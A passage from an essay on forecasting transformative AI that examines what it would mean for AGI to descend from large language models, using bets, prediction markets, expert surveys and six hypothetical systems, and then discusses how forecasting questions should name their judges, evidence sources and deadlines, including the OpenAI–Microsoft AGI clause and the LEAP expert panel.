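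Distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, falls between the two. The new model gains much of the old one's knowledge without receiving any of its weights. The 75% question excludes models distilled into a non-transformer design. A rule that counted them would also need to set a minimum amount of imitation, since language models now write a good deal of the web text used to train other models.

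Harth's criterion was that no new breakthrough should be needed. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) similarly took "current methods" to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledged that this wasn't a precise definition. Under that definition, it seems defensible to say either that the models of 2026 use the methods of 2019 or that they don't. Transformers, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning all existed in 2019, so one could say that these models contain no qualitatively new idea. One could also say that training a model by reinforcement to reason at length before answering was such an idea.

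Small improvements also compound. If they tripled training efficiency every year, then after ten years the same result would take about 1/59,000 of the computing, even without a breakthrough in any single year.

Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) sets a threshold for how different a design must be to count as new. The answer is no only if the leading design is "at least as different from Transformers as Transformers are from RNNs", the recurrent networks that came before them. Applying this test still takes judgement, but the judge has a known case to compare with.

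The last option is to leave the verdict to experts. Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving AGI* resolves as no if, among other things, the AI community reaches a consensus that AGI needs a fundamentally different approach. But the experts will also need a criterion. If some judge by architecture and others by training, they can agree on every fact about a system and never reach a consensus on whether it descends from large language models.

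### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet on whether transformers will keep their lead is due to end on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made it in 2022. Frankle bet that "a Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on that date in most of the tasks for which natural language processing has benchmarks, and Rush bet against it. The proposition is as given in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the bet for play money.

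While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that nothing important was different. Code from 2017 would still look much like current code. He was also interested in S4, a state-space model from a university laboratory with a fairly small budget, and he wanted to support that kind of exploration. But when Potts (2022) suggested in *Podcast episode* that October that Rush was going to win, Rush replied that he expected to lose.

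He reasoned that training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes rival designs harder to try. These reasons have little to do with whether the transformer is the best possible design, and he called his prediction as much a bet on the "sociology of science" as on language processing.

Rush and Frankle had also left the terms vague. Potts asked whether diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it in steps, would count as different. Rush gave the example of Imagen, an image generator that relied mostly on a transformer called T5 to interpret the user's text. Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Potts pointed out that Rush could lose just by being too generous.

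The word "like" helps Frankle in several ways. A transformer remains transformer-like whatever improvements developers add to it, so a rival architecture has to beat transformers that may use its best ideas. Some rivals, such as linear attention, are also mathematically close to transformers, so they might count as transformer-like themselves. The few rulings so far have favored Frankle too. A trader who asked Rush about mixtures of experts reported that they count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers.

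Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines "transformer-like" very broadly. The definition permits memory layers, recurrent layers, convolutions and models that generate many words at once. It requires self-attention or a close approximation at the core, but a model could do most of its computation by other means and still qualify.

Forecasters have disagreed a good deal about the wager. Metaculus' version of the question (will_aldred and elifland, 2024) stood at 72% in October 2024, with 13 people forecasting, and at 98% in November 2025, with 19. On Manifold, where more than 120 people have traded, the probability was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

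It's tempting to blame the difference on play money, which traders may not want to tie up for years. But anyone who was sure of a yes in April could have made a 56% profit by January. Another possibility is that the two groups agreed about the technology and read "like" differently. Suppose everyone thought there was a 60% chance that ordinary transformers would lead and a 40% chance that hybrids would. Someone who thought a hybrid had a 95% chance of counting would forecast

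0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98

and someone who gave it a 10% chance would forecast

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

These match the two published numbers because I chose the inputs to fit. The example shows that a gap of 34 points can arise without any disagreement about AI, but not that this one did. At least one Manifold trader asked whether hybrids would qualify and was told yes, provided that the other components wouldn't count as breakthroughs on their own.

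Frankle will almost certainly win. In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) still described attention as the mechanism underlying the current AI revolution. But the search for a successor is serious. In June Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) read his move as a sign that the industry wants more than larger transformers, including models that can maintain an internal state as circumstances change. If he succeeds by adding such a state to a transformer, the result will probably still be transformer-like.

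### Six hard cases

A criterion is easier to judge when we apply it to particular systems. Imagine that each of these is the first to meet whatever standard we have chosen for transformative AI:

- *The reinforcement learner.* Developers pre-train a transformer on text, but it gets most of its useful ability from reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 model was an early step in this direction. According to Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, it showed that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour.
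- *The hybrid.* Developers pre-train it on next-token prediction, but attention makes up only 8% of the layers that mix tokens. The rest are state-space layers.
- *The text diffusion model.* A transformer learns to repair corrupted text. It writes by refining a whole passage several times instead of adding one token after another.
- *The continual learner.* It starts as an ordinary language model and then goes on changing its own weights for years as it works, using a method that nobody has invented yet.
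- *The world-model system.* A large transformer trained on video predicts what would happen after each possible action and plans accordingly, again by some method still to be invented. It calls a much smaller language model when it has to read or write.
- *The machine-designed successor.* Language-model agents invent a completely new kind of network without attention, and train it from scratch in simulated environments.

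The table applies the criteria as the question writers worded them, and "yes" means the system counts as a descendant. For lineage, it gives the closest thing the main network inherits. The column for experts is a guess.

| System | Architecture | Training | 75% share | Lineage | No new breakthrough | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights | Yes | Probably yes |
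| Hybrid | No | Yes | No | Method | Yes | Probably yes |
| Text diffusion model | Yes | No | No | Method | Yes | Divided |
| Continual learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights | No | Divided |
| World-model system | Yes | No | No | Method | No | Probably no |
| Machine-designed successor | No | No | No | Neither | No | Divided |

Tests based on architecture and on training give opposite answers for the hybrid, the diffusion model and the world-model system. The world-model system is the most troubling case, because some of the best-known sceptics say that AI needs to learn from the physical world instead of from text. If a system that learned this way transformed the economy, they would have been right about how to build it. A question based on architecture would still resolve against them, because the system used attention.

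Hybrid models already exist, and whether they count as transformers depends on the question. A trader on Manifold described one from Nvidia, Nemotron-H, in which state-space blocks replace 92% of the attention layers and triple the throughput. A system built like that would not be a transformer under the majority rule for the first AGI, but it would be one under the long definition of "transformer-like", which permits other layers in combination with attention. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats "a significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as a meaningfully different design, so the same model could count there as a major departure from transformers.

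The breakthrough criterion classifies the continual learner differently from the other criteria. Every weight in the system started out in a language model, but the ability that made the system transformative might come entirely from the new learning method. After ten years of changes, the weights might retain hardly anything of their original values.

Only the reinforcement learner gets a yes throughout, and that depends on the training criterion referring to the main *pre-training* objective. If the question writer had written "main training objective", a system that spent 90% of its training on reinforcement learning would get a no.

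Ruth, from the example at the beginning, gave a probability of 0.9 that transformative AI would come from language models if it arrived by the end of 2036. Suppose that she divides the possibilities like this: reinforcement learner 20%, hybrid 25%, diffusion model 5%, continual learner 25%, world-model system 15% and machine-designed successor 10%. She was counting anything that inherits at least a method, which gives 90%. The other criteria give quite different answers:

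| Criterion | Ruth's probability of descent | Her probability of the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits weights or method | 90% | 54% |
| Training | 70% | 42% |
| Architecture | 65% | 39% |
| No new breakthrough | 50% | 30% |
| 75% share | 45% | 27% |

The last column shows the result of multiplying by 0.6, the probability she gave to transformative AI arriving in time. Changing only the meaning of one word lowers her probability for the whole claim from more than half to about one in four.

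Companies often don't disclose how their best models work, which makes descent harder to judge. In that case, the question about the first AGI relies on the developer's description of the system, so a company that called its model "post-transformer" to impress investors could decide the answer. Under the 75% rule, missing information means no. The question about the best model at the end of 2027 stays open until somebody publishes the architecture. If a system's design were never disclosed, these three rules could give a yes, a no and no answer, respectively.

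### The survey of AI researchers

People often cite one survey result as evidence that language models are a dead end. In a March 2025 report on the future of AI from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

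The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. People chose which topics to answer, so the 76% is a share of those who answered the questions on AGI. A little over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. If the response rate for AGI was in that range, the 76% reflects the views of about 150 to 260 people, who may well have been the ones with the strongest opinions.

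The survey's wording matters more than its sample. The wording sets no deadline, and "unlikely" could mean 5% to one person and 35% to another. It also covers all current approaches, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed to language models. That inference is sound as far as it goes, because if scaling up all current approaches would probably fail, scaling up language models alone would probably fail too.

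But the result is about whether current approaches are enough, and it gives almost no information about whether AGI will descend from language models. Someone who expects AGI to be a language model with one additional invention would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who expects researchers to abandon language models and start again. Both are counted in the 76%, even though they disagree about nearly everything that a question about the route to AGI is supposed to settle.

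The answers on reasoning suggest that many respondents expected a mixture. Almost 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* likewise reported that most AAAI members wanted a lot of this older kind of AI alongside neural networks. It isn't clear how anyone would measure whether half of a system's techniques are symbolic. Under Manifold's 75% rule, symbolic planners don't count because they have no trainable weights. A system that AAAI members would call half symbolic could therefore count as 100% language model under that rule.

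The survey's respondents also answered before AI began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics, and some of them would probably answer differently now. Others could reply that the systems behind these results already use more than scale, so their answers would still depend on what "current approaches" means.

### Sufficient, a main component, or a historical cause

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims. Language models could be *sufficient*, meaning developers could reach transformative AI by improving them in familiar ways. They could be a *main component* of a system that also needs something new. Or they could be a *historical cause* of transformative AI, because revenue from them funded the research or researchers used them to do some of it, even if the final system contains no language model.

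Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejects the first claim and accepts the second. Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* reports that he thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory, but denies that language models are a dead end. He expects large foundation models, which include language models, to be a key component of the final system. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, said after leaving the company that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology the field will need. If Hassabis's expectations came true, he would win a bet that language models will be a main component, even though a journalist could quote both men as doubting them. We can't tell from Tworek's remark which side of that bet he would take.

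Harth's prediction also combined the claims. He firmly denied that language models were sufficient, but only suggested they might not be a component.

Manifold's prices show how much depends on which claim people are trading.

| What has to be true | Price of yes |
|---|---|
| A language model that is AGI is possible, whether or not anyone builds it | 74% |
| The first AGI does most of its mixing of tokens by attention | 51%, later 44% |
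| AGI comes from the "current LLM framework", without a new technology | 19% |
| Transformers reach AGI without further breakthroughs | 7% |

The 74% is for Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, which resolves as yes if there is an architecture that would "unambiguously count as both an LLM and AGI" and could have been trained and run using all the world's computers at the time. As one trader complained, it can hardly ever resolve as no, because someone would have to show that no possible language model would work. It also doesn't help forecast which route will lead to AGI, because something else could get there sooner even if language models are capable of it.

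The 7% comes from the question that quotes Hassabis and Tworek, which offers four answers. Another 50% is on transformers remaining key while breakthroughs improve on them. These add up to 57% for transformers being at least a main component, which is not far from the market price for the first AGI being a transformer. Of the rest, 38% is on a paradigm shift and 5% is on a large foundation model of some other design.

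None of these prices deserves much weight as a forecast. Only nine people had traded on the four-way question, and on the 74% question a single purchase of 500 units of play money once moved the price from 40% to 65%. The groups of traders also differ. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a range from 7% to 74%, and the prices fall in the order we would expect from the questions' wording.

No market here covers the claim about historical cause, because it is too easy to satisfy. Language models have attracted enormous investment in chips and data centres, so any AI system of the 2030s will probably run on hardware that exists partly because of them. In this sense, almost every such system will descend from language models. A question worth forecasting would have to be narrower, such as whether language-model agents proposed the design that worked. The developer's records might show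 that, but not whether people would have found the same design a year later.

If the first transformative system is an improved language model, then language models are also its main component and one of its causes. But language models could be a cause without being a component, as with the machine-designed successor.

### Fixing the line now or leaving it to later judges

There is a respectable argument for waiting. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that people often can't tell what a discovery is until later theory gives them the concepts for it. In one of his examples, Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in the 1770s but took it for ordinary air with something removed. Antoine Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct substance and rebuilt chemistry around it. Kuhn thought that exactly who discovered oxygen, and when, was the wrong sort of question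 to ask.

The transformer has a similar history. In 2014 researchers added attention to recurrent networks to improve machine translation. A judge at the time would reasonably have called the result a recurrent network with a useful extra. Three years later, "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence and kept the attention, and the extra became the basis of the next paradigm. Nobody can tell from the hybrids of 2026 whether their state-space layers are the start of another paradigm or a passing attempt to save memory.

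People working within a paradigm also have trouble seeing its limits. Computing Community Consortium (2025) quotes a researcher named Jensen as saying that in all sciences "the current paradigm always seems like the final one", because scientists concentrate on exploiting it and overlook what it does badly. Someone who writes a rule today will probably define language models by the features that seem essential now, just as a rule written in 2015 might have defined language AI by recurrence.

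However, a judge who waits until 2036 will know who benefits from each answer. By then, companies will have chosen names for their systems that help sell them. People already use "language model" for systems that handle images and sound, and it could eventually mean any large neural network. The enthusiasts would then win by default, whereas the sceptics would win if the term became an embarrassing word for old technology. Kuhn noted that textbooks written after a revolution tend to make it look like steady progress, which is a reason to distrust the winners' labels.

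Until the forecast is judged, forecasters who don't know what will count as descending from large language models also have to guess what the judge will think, as the traders on the Rush–Frankle wager apparently did. This makes their probabilities less informative about AI.

It seems better to settle the known cases in advance and leave only unforeseen ones to the judges. A question writer could choose a criterion, apply it to the six systems above, and publish the answers with the question. For any other system, the judges would ask which of the six it most resembled. They would still have discretion, but they would be comparing systems instead of deciding what a language model essentially is.

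My main criterion would be whether the part of the system that does most of the reasoning and planning began as a network pre-trained mainly to predict text. I chose "predict text" over the narrower "predict the next token" to include the diffusion model, which learns to fill in missing or corrupted words. The criterion also includes the reinforcement learner, the hybrid and the continual learner, but excludes the world-model system and the machine-designed successor. This is close to what enthusiasts and sceptics have been arguing about, since sceptics usually object to learning from text and seldom to attention as such.

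The phrase "most of the reasoning and planning" is hard to apply to a system with several networks, because even the developer may not know which network does most of it. Counting parameters would be more objective but, as the trillion-parameter example showed, could easily give the wrong answer. A practical test would be to replace each network in turn with a weaker one and see which replacement reduces the system's performance most. Developers already run experiments of this kind on their own models, but an outsider would need their cooperation.

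The forecast should ask about a new breakthrough in a separate question. Hassabis could then say yes to both text-trained origins and a new breakthrough, which is what he believes, and Harth could say yes to the breakthrough and give any probability to the origins. To fix the meaning of "new", the writer can attach a list of the techniques in use on the day the question opens. The writer should also specify how large an advance has to be. For example, an advance could count if reaching the same result without it would have taken at least 100 times as much computing. For the largest systems, that comparison would be too expensive to run in full, so the judges would have to estimate it from smaller models.

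## Naming the judge, the evidence and the deadline

Phrases like "most of the reasoning and planning" require a good deal of judgment to apply, so a question has to name its resolver before anyone forecasts. Question writers mostly choose from seven kinds of resolver.

| Resolver | Cost | Likely bias | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistic | Almost nothing | The agency measures what its usual readers need | The agency changes its method, publishes late or stops |
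| Platform's administrators | Some staff time | Towards literal readings | The rules no longer fit the world, or the platform closes |
| Question's author | Nothing | The author's own bets and reputation | The author loses interest or can't be reached |
| Panel chosen by the two sides | Fees and a lot of time | Each side picks sympathetic judges | Deadlock |
| Majority of a standing expert panel | High to run, low for each extra question | Opinions common among people who join such panels | Members leave, or the panel ends |
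| Company's declaration, checked by outsiders | Audits and lawyers | The company's commercial interests | The company never declares anything |
| Language model with a fixed prompt | Little, apart from testing it | Whatever its training and sources favour | It misreads the evidence, or nobody can still run it |

### Official sources and human judges

Even an official source may not record exactly what people were forecasting. In November 2025, traders were betting on the day a US government shutdown would end, and the market's rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which describes this case, also reports that someone allegedly edited the online map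 used to settle a market about territory in Ukraine in order to change the result. National statistics are harder to tamper with, but the writer still has to specify how to treat revised figures, as the growth bet does.

A second source doesn't help if it disagrees with the first. Traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contracts' two sources, "official information" and a "consensus of credible reporting", therefore pointed to different winners.

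Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, uses the same two kinds of source to settle its question on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Under the rules, as reproduced by the data site Struct, information from OpenAI is the primary source, but credible reporting "will also be used". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates this wording C, noting that it has multiple sources and no tie-break.

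The announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September showed why that matters. According to Siegler, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman is certainly an official representative of OpenAI, but it is much less clear whether he announced that the company had created an AGI.

Disputes on Polymarket go to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. This is inexpensive, but the voters may have bet on the outcome. One market, with more than $200 million in bets, asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. He came to a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets described as a suit, and the market at first resolved yes. Token holders disputed this, and the answer became no. Disputes over whether AGI has arrived are even more likely, because "AGI" is less clearly defined than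 "suit".

The administrators of a platform such as Metaculus don't normally have money on the answer, but they have only the written rules to go by. They may have to void a question when the rules no longer fit the circumstances, as with the Loebner Prize. On Manifold, the question's author normally decides. The author knows what the words were supposed to mean but can have a stake in the answer, as Benaich does when he grades his own predictions. It helps if the author promises not to bet and publishes a ruling each time someone asks about a borderline case.

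Marcus and Brundage left the judging of their ten tasks to a panel. Each side in such a bet will probably nominate a sympathetic judge, so the third judge often decides the outcome. The two sides should choose that judge before anyone forecasts. Once a dispute starts, both can guess how each candidate would vote, and the side that expects to lose has a reason to reject them all.

Panels also cost money. Three judges paid $1,000 a day to review the evidence for two days would cost $6,000, more than a quarter of what Marcus and Brundage staked between them. Even the financial industry, which can afford good judges, has trouble with panels. Committees of large market participants vote on whether a company or country has defaulted on its debts, and their decision determines who gets paid under credit default swaps, a kind of insurance contract. Critics accuse these committees of secrecy, conflicts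 of interest and inconsistent decisions.

### A language model with a fixed prompt

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote the article for a16z crypto, proposes using a language model as the judge. The question's author would choose a model version, an exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record them on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Forecasters could inspect these choices before betting. On the closing date, the model would read the evidence and answer the question. Hall works with the research lab of an investor in blockchain companies, which has an obvious interest in the idea, but his argument doesn't depend on the blockchain.

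He argues that nobody can bribe the model and that it has no bets of its own. It will make mistakes, but forecasters can allow for them if they are predictable. He concedes that a model might invent a fact, that someone might plant stories in its sources, and that a cheat could try to influence its training data years in advance.

Using a language model as the judge is harder for a ten-year question than for a bet on next month's election. The company that offers the model may have withdrawn it by 2036, so the author would need one with downloadable weights and would have to keep a copy. Anyone else with a copy could then test thousands of versions of a press release until one produced the answer they wanted. The model would also be ten years out of date and might have to judge systems unlike anything in its training data. Although the model has no money at stake, its developer may care a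 great deal about whether language models led to transformative AI.

A language model therefore suits narrow jobs, such as checking whether a published score passed 90%. The author can run it 100 times on each of the six hard cases about descent before giving it anything harder. If it classifies the hybrid as a language model in 60 runs but not in the other 40, the term is still ambiguous even though the prompt is fixed.

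### A majority of a standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they would do so, if they ever did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

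- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The 90th-percentile professional is better than 90% of the people in the same job. Fixing this standard at 2025 is sensible, because professionals who use AI will keep improving and would otherwise raise the standard each year. The word "every" makes the definition strict, since a system that met the standard in all occupations but one would fail. The cost limit is generous. If a professional does a task for $80, an AI that does it for $400 still qualifies, though hardly any employer would choose it. The definition is therefore mostly about capability, although "commercially available" rules out a model that its developer keeps for internal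 use.

Part of the definition is still open to interpretation. If an accountant has 50 kinds of task, it could require the AI to do 45 of them, or to do the ones that fill 90% of the working week. A footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit. In an occupation with 100,000 members, about 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, but only one is the best. A panelist who voted by the footnote might therefore say yes years later than one who voted by the definition.

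With the majority rule, nobody has to settle all this now. Panelists voting in 2040 will have seen the systems and can interpret "economically useful" accordingly. They can also weigh whatever evidence there is, so nobody has to test an AI in every occupation. The Metaculus question that is still unresolved pending a test on Montezuma's Revenge has no provision for a vote based on other evidence.

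The price is that participants are forecasting the panel's opinion:

P(majority says yes) = P(AGI) × P(majority says yes, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority says yes, given no AGI)

Suppose Lena gives AGI a 0.3 chance of existing by the end of 2036. If it does exist, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a majority will say so by then, and if it doesn't, a 0.05 chance that a majority will wrongly say it does. Her probability that a majority will say AGI exists is therefore (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.215. Treating that as her probability of AGI would understate it by more than a quarter.

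The panel's majority view can also change without any member changing their mind. Suppose 135 of 300 members, or 45%, think AGI exists. If 35 of the others leave, the same 135 people make up 51% of the panel, and the answer becomes yes. The result also depends on who can vote. In 2025 LEAP had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, so if all of them counted as panelists, the public could form a majority even if no expert agreed. The institute had planned to run the panel through 2028, but the median expert didn't expect a majority to recognise AGI until about 2050.

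A question writer can deal with the first two problems by fixing the electorate:

> The voters are the experts who belonged to the panel on the day this question opened. The vote is valid if at least half of them take part.

Ten years is probably about as long as such a list would stay usable.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress), similar to those in its survey of economists. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

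Two readers objected that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, not those probabilities. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may well have a 90% chance of winning. The report had also left out the words "best match". Panelists have to choose one of the three scenarios, so the rapid one can be the best match without much resembling reality.

An example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Omar thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, he expects 85% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, 10%. The average share he expects is

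0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

The institute scores answers by their squared distance from the result, so his best answer is 25%, even though his probability of rapid progress is 20% and the share he thinks most likely is 10%. Respondents were unlikely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself. They wanted a question they could score in 2030, and they couldn't score a direct question about progress if people still disagreed about which scenario came true. They also trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any single member's. Even if a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of his colleagues' answers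 is useful. And they pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several other questions.

Their reasons for asking about the vote are good, and other research has found that people who predict fellow forecasters' answers well tend to be good at predicting events. But we still can't infer a probability from a predicted share of the vote. One of the critics suggested that respondents first give their own probability for each scenario and then predict how the panel would vote, ideally including how it would vote if progress really were rapid. Only the predictions about the panel could be scored, but nobody would have to guess what respondents themselves believe.

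### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake in the meaning of AGI than any forecaster. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in 2023, in exchange for rights to use OpenAI's models, but only those from before AGI. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", so OpenAI controlled a decision that would cost Microsoft a great deal.

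*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test sets a specific figure, but profit is a poor proxy for AGI because a company could earn $100 billion from a very popular chatbot, or build an AGI and give it away. The word "ability" also brings back the problem of feasibility, since somebody would have to judge what the systems could earn before they had earned it.

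In October 2025 the two companies brought in outsiders. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Quite a lot depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
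- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not a late one, because it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built an AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The announcement also didn't name the experts or include their definition of AGI, which made their verdict very hard for outsiders to forecast.

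The arrangement lasted six months, until April 2026. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this to reporters in September.

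The two companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI, but they ended up replacing it with dates in their contract. OpenAI said one benefit of the change was greater predictability. Forecasters can't rely on dates alone, because they want to know about AGI or transformative AI itself. But they can set a deadline like the 2030 limit on research rights, which guaranteed that the matter would end on a known date even if the panel never met.

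A forecaster who relies on a company's declaration is also forecasting what the company will choose to say. RyanBeck (2024) asked Metaculus users *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, and in November 2025 they gave it a 1% chance. In early June 2026 the price on Polymarket's question about OpenAI was 12%. Neither number is much evidence about AI, since Brockman could have changed the second with one clear statement, which after April would not have affected the payments to Microsoft.

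Employees may know about such an announcement in advance. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that AI companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million at the time. If a company's own action decides the outcome, the rules should at least bar its employees from betting. Requiring the company to pass an outside test is better still, because a press release then can't settle the question.

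### Built, announced, released or recognised

A forecaster who predicts that transformative AI will "arrive" by the end of 2036 needs to specify which event counts as arrival. Suppose a developer finishes a qualifying system in October 2036, announces it in February 2037 and starts selling it in June, and a panel accepts it as transformative in 2039. The forecast was right if "arrive" means that someone has built the system, but wrong if it means that the system has been announced, put on sale or accepted by the panel.

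| Event | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Built | "Dated records show that the developer had a working version of the system by 31 December 2036." |
| Announced | "By 31 December 2036 the developer stated publicly that the system met the criteria below." |
| Released | "By 31 December 2036 at least 1,000 customers with no other connection to the developer could use the system." |
| Recognised | "By 31 December 2036 a majority of the named panel had voted that the system met the criteria below." |

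A security agency would want the first of these, and a labour ministry would want the third. The second is the easiest to check, but it depends on what a company chooses to say. The fourth includes the time the panel takes to decide, so it gives the latest date unless the panel is too easily convinced.

The date of the event should be separate from the date by which the evidence has to appear. The traders who correctly predicted the end of the government shutdown lost because their rules treated the two as the same. A writer can avoid that with two sentences:

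> The event must happen by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2036. The resolver will consider evidence published up to 31 December 2038.

The extra two years matter most for systems that developers keep secret. Outsiders learned what the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof could do only because OpenAI chose to talk about it. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that someone builds a qualifying system by the deadline, and a 0.5 chance that such a system is still secret on that day. The chance that a resolver could then answer yes is only 0.2. If half of those secret systems become public within two years, it rises to 0.3. In the remaining 0.1, a qualifying system exists but the question still resolves no. No wording can prevent this, because the resolver wouldn't know about the system.

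The rules can deal with a system that a developer boasts about but won't let anyone examine:

> A system counts only if the named examiners have tested it or inspected its test records before the evidence deadline. The developer's statements alone are not enough.

This will sometimes produce a wrong no. Without it, though, any company could produce a yes by making a claim that nobody could check.

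Secrecy about a system's design calls for a different rule. People may be able to see perfectly well that an AI has transformed the economy while its developer refuses to explain how it works. In that case the event has happened and only the route is unknown:

The resolver will rely on technical documents and on what the developer shows the examiners in confidence, and will disregard marketing names. If these don't establish how the system began, the question about its origins is void, but the question about the event remains valid.

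### Late figures and missing judges

If the answer depends on a growth figure, the question has to specify which revision counts and how long to wait for it:

> The resolver will use the third published estimate for the final quarter of 2036. If it has not appeared by 31 December 2037, the resolver will use the latest estimate available on that day.

Over ten years an agency may also change its method or drop the series altogether, so the question needs a replacement:

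> If the source closes or changes its method, the resolver will use the successor its publisher names. If there is none, the panel will estimate the figure the old method would have given.

People disappear as well. They change jobs, fall ill, join one of the companies they are supposed to judge, or simply stop answering emails about a bet from 2026. It's tempting to write that "a panel of experts" will decide and to find the experts later, but by then both sides will know whom they want. A list of names with deadlines is more reliable:

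> A decides the question. If A has taken a job with a developer whose system is being judged, or has not answered within 60 days, B decides instead. C replaces B under the same conditions. If none of them has decided by 31 December 2039, the question is void.

Voiding a question is sometimes the only honest result, but it isn't neutral. A world that AI has transformed is also one in which a statistical agency, a forecasting website or a panel is more likely to have closed. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of transformation by the deadline, and that the question would end up void 40% of the time if it happened and 5% of the time if it didn't. Among the cases that get an answer, the share of yeses is

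(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

A forecaster who is scored only if the question resolves should therefore answer 0.21, even though she believes the probability is 0.3. Each replacement source or judge that allows the question to resolve narrows this gap.

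## Asking for probabilities

Once a question has a judge and a deadline, an interviewer can put it to forecasters. Asking separately about the event and the route distinguishes people like Tom and Ines and lets the interviewer check the answers against each other.

### Interviewing one forecaster

An interviewer could proceed like this:

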